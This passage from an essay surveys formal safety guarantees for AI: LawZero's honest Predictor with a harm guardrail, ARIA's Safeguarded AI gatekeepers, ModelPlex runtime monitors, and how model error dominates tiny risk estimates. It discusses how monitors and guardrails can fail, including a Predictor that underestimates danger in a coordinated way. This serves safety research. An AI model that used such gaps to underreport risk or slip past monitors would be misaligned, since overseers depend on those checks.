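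Bengio and colleagues note that this convergence to the KL-closest model, described earlier, also happens here when the data are independent.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about will never have the true model of that world among its hypotheses. The agent's memory is a small part of the world, so it can't hold a complete model, which would also have to include the agent and its own reasoning. Without the true model among the hypotheses, the usual guarantees of Bayesian learning no longer hold. If a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are 40% heads and 60% heads, the posterior never settles. After 10,000 flips, the log-odds between the two hypotheses have a standard deviation of about 40, so the learner will typically be almost certain of one false hypothesis, and it may later become just as certain of the other.

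Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also assume that the set of theories contains a correct one. They defend this by allowing any causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code of unlimited length, which would cover every known scientific model. This partly answers the objection, because the set no longer has to fit in a computer. But they acknowledge that the exact posterior over the set is generally intractable, so a computer has to approximate it, and a correct theory doesn't protect the robot if the approximation never finds it.

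The limit holds even if the procedure keeps no completely true theory, as long as some theory it keeps gives at least the true probability of harm for the action in question. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues' 2024 paper lists partial theories, which would describe only what is relevant to the danger, as an open problem.

### LawZero and ARIA in 2026

The 2026 paper comes from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025. Its planned system, Scientist AI, centres on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. A separate guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor's estimate of the resulting harm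 is too high.

The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. The limit is the product of two factors:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss
- the most that training can multiply that share

Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors are small. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in training rewards it for doing so.

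This is a guarantee of honesty, and an honest Predictor can be wrong. The paper measures harm by the posterior, not by the world's true probabilities, and leaves out honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also says that its theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The kind of model error described for the robot therefore remains, and an honest Predictor that had learned only Q would report 1 in 730.

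LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". LawZero wants to use the Predictor to monitor other companies' AI systems. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in April 2026 that the same kind of mathematics could produce a safe agent, but the published case doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reports that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and fear that it will come too late. LawZero was still building the system in November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

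The other programme, Safeguarded AI, has changed more. Dalrymple launched it, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on it. The original plan was to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped the strand that would have developed specialised AI for this work because general models had improved so fast that he expected them to supply many of the needed abilities. The programme moved the £18 million to its mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple is now an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme,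 which runs until the end of 2027.

Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither she nor Dalrymple gives the difficulty of modelling the physical world as a reason for the change of focus, and physical systems such as energy grids remain a later goal. But the programme now focuses on areas where accurate models are easiest to get.

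### Asking less of the model

Andrew Dickson raised a broader objection to guaranteed safe AI in 2024. He argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models or measurements of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about what a powerful AI will do there. Proponents can reply that a safety proof doesn't need an accurate model if the model's errors overstate the danger.

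Dalrymple and colleagues ask for this where it is feasible. Their definition requires a world model that covers all safety-relevant effects and conservatively over-approximates them, so that it allows everything the world can do and perhaps more. For the robot, such a model could keep each sensor's tested error rates without any assumption about how the sensors are related, as in the earlier range for a double alarm. The same reasoning gives a probability of at most 0.01 that a person is present and both sensors are silent, and at least 0.72 that nobody is present and both are silent. The probability that a person is present when both sensors are silent is therefore at most 0.01 / 0.73, or 1 in 73.

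This limit is true and only slightly more cautious than the correct 1 in 82. It would also have stopped the verifier from certifying the robot at 1 in 500. The reply works well here because engineers can test each sensor. For an AI system that advises millions of people, it is much harder to say what possibilities a model would have to include, and a model that included every possibility could not support any guarantee.

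Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, applies the same idea to learning. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than one, and the agent judges a plan by its worst expected result within the set. A hypothesis can then specify that A misses 10% of people without specifying anything about B. The world only has to lie inside one of the sets, so the agent doesn't need a complete description of it. This answers Demski and Garrabrant's objection in principle, but an engineer can still choose the wrong sets, as happened with the robot's credal circuit. Ammann's thesis likewise calls for tools that can handle both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty without probabilities.

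Model error is also easier to limit in narrow domains such as software. A program's source code precisely describes what the program should do, so a proof about the code leaves less room for model error than a proof about a warehouse. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Such a proof still assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled and that the specification rules out the right things. As proofs become easier to produce, she writes, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. ARIA's 2026 funding call therefore had one track for building verified components and another for attacking them.

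### Checking the model while the machine runs

An engineer can also leave the model unchanged and watch for when it stops being true. Ammann's thesis includes monitors that check whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model. In 2014, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published ModelPlex, a method for building such monitors. It applies to machines whose software makes decisions in steps while physical quantities such as speed change continuously.

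The engineer first proves that the machine is safe in the model. ModelPlex then produces a formula from the model for a monitor to check as the machine runs. The formula compares the last measurements with the current ones and is true only if the model permits that change. ModelPlex derives the formula by logical proof, so the monitor is guaranteed to check what the safety proof assumed. As long as every check succeeds and the measurements are right, the safety proof applies to the real machine. When a check fails, a simple backup takes over, for example by braking.

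Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, and the model assumes that its brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second. Under this assumption, the robot needs at most 2 metres to stop. The safety proof then shows that it will not hit a person who is standing still if it starts braking at least 2 metres away.

When the robot brakes, the monitor checks that its speed falls by at least 0.1 metres per second in every tenth of a second. On an oil patch the speed falls by only 0.05, so the monitor detects the problem at once. But at that rate the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so if it braked 2 metres from someone, the warning comes too late. ModelPlex therefore also has monitors that check, before the robot acts, that the action stays safe even if the physics deviates from the model by up to a stated amount. The engineer has to choose that amount, and if the oil is more slippery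 than she allowed for, the robot could still hit someone.

Probabilistic models are harder to monitor in this way. Q gives every pair of alarm readings a probability above zero, so no single reading can contradict it, and the auditor needs a statistical test on many readings. By contrast, a single disagreement could rule out a model in which the sensors always agree. A monitor also can't check what it doesn't measure. When the alarms are silent, the danger is that the detector has missed a person, and the alarm readings are the same whether or not someone is there.

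### When the computed risk is tiny

A safety case often ends in a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the probability of disaster if the analysis is sound. To get the total risk, one has to add the case in which it isn't:

total risk = (risk if sound × probability that the analysis is sound) + (risk if unsound × probability that it is unsound)

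Suppose a circuit returns a risk of exactly one in a billion. The auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and in that case she would put the risk at one in 10,000.

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the exact answer. Almost all of it comes from the second term, which the circuit did not compute. If a better design cut the computed risk to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only 0.1%.

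Doubt about the model will almost always raise a computed risk that is nearly zero, because practically any other value is higher. It could just as well lower a moderate risk as raise it, but the correction would be small anyway.

In an extreme case reported in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. That could be the total risk only if the chance of a flaw in the physics, multiplied by the chance of disaster given the flaw, were also below 10⁻⁴⁰. No record of past scientific errors could justify a bound that low.

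The formula also applies to the Bayesian limit on harm. If the limit is one in a million and holds with 95% probability, the theorem sets no limit on the risk in the remaining 5% of cases. On its own, it therefore shows only that the total risk is at most about 5%, before the auditor allows for a missing theory.

### Where the two judged numbers can come from

An estimate of the probability that the analysis is unsound can start from the track record of published research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues also use the number of steps in an argument to estimate its chance of error. One analysis for an American accelerator used about 30 steps to put the risk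 of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. A gap in the safety argument did turn up after the accelerator had been running for five years.

An analysis is sound if its theory and model are adequate and its calculation is correct. If the chances of failure are 0.1% for the theory, 1% for the model and 0.1% for the calculation, the analysis has about a 1.2% chance of being unsound, and a perfect calculation lowers this only to about 1.1%. Exact inference and machine-checked proofs mostly reduce calculation errors, which are a small part of the total risk in this example.

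An auditor can use her own organisation's history to estimate the chance that a model has a serious structural error. If 40 earlier models passed the same review and two later turned out to have such an error, 5% is a reasonable starting estimate. If none did, the 95% upper limit is still about 7%. She should count only models that somebody checked against real outcomes, because nobody would have noticed any errors in the others.

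The risk if the analysis is unsound is harder to judge, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea of it for the collider. For the robot, the auditor can work out what a specific failure would do. With five alarms, the circuit gives a one in 531,442 chance that someone is in the aisle when all the alarms are silent. If the alarms were all copies, that risk would be one in 82. A 1% chance that they are copies brings the total risk to about one in 8,100. If she can't name the failure, she can use how often someone is in the aisle regardless of the alarms, which is 10% of the time. A 1% chance that the alarms are worthless then gives a total risk of about one in 1,000.

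Often only expert judgement is left. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk assessment, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is also a choice. It helps to use the formula in reverse, to work out what the experts would have to believe for the risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues do this for the collider, where a disaster would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They see no basis for such confidence without a further argument.

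Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though any argument might be wrong. Their example is dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of destroying the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They add that even if their own method had a 90% chance of being wrong, a reported risk of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

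A second, independent argument reduces the risk most. If each argument has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the example drops from one in a million to about one in 90 million. But two arguments can share a flaw. A second circuit trained on the same log would probably repeat the first one's mistakes, so a camera count in the aisle would be a better second check.
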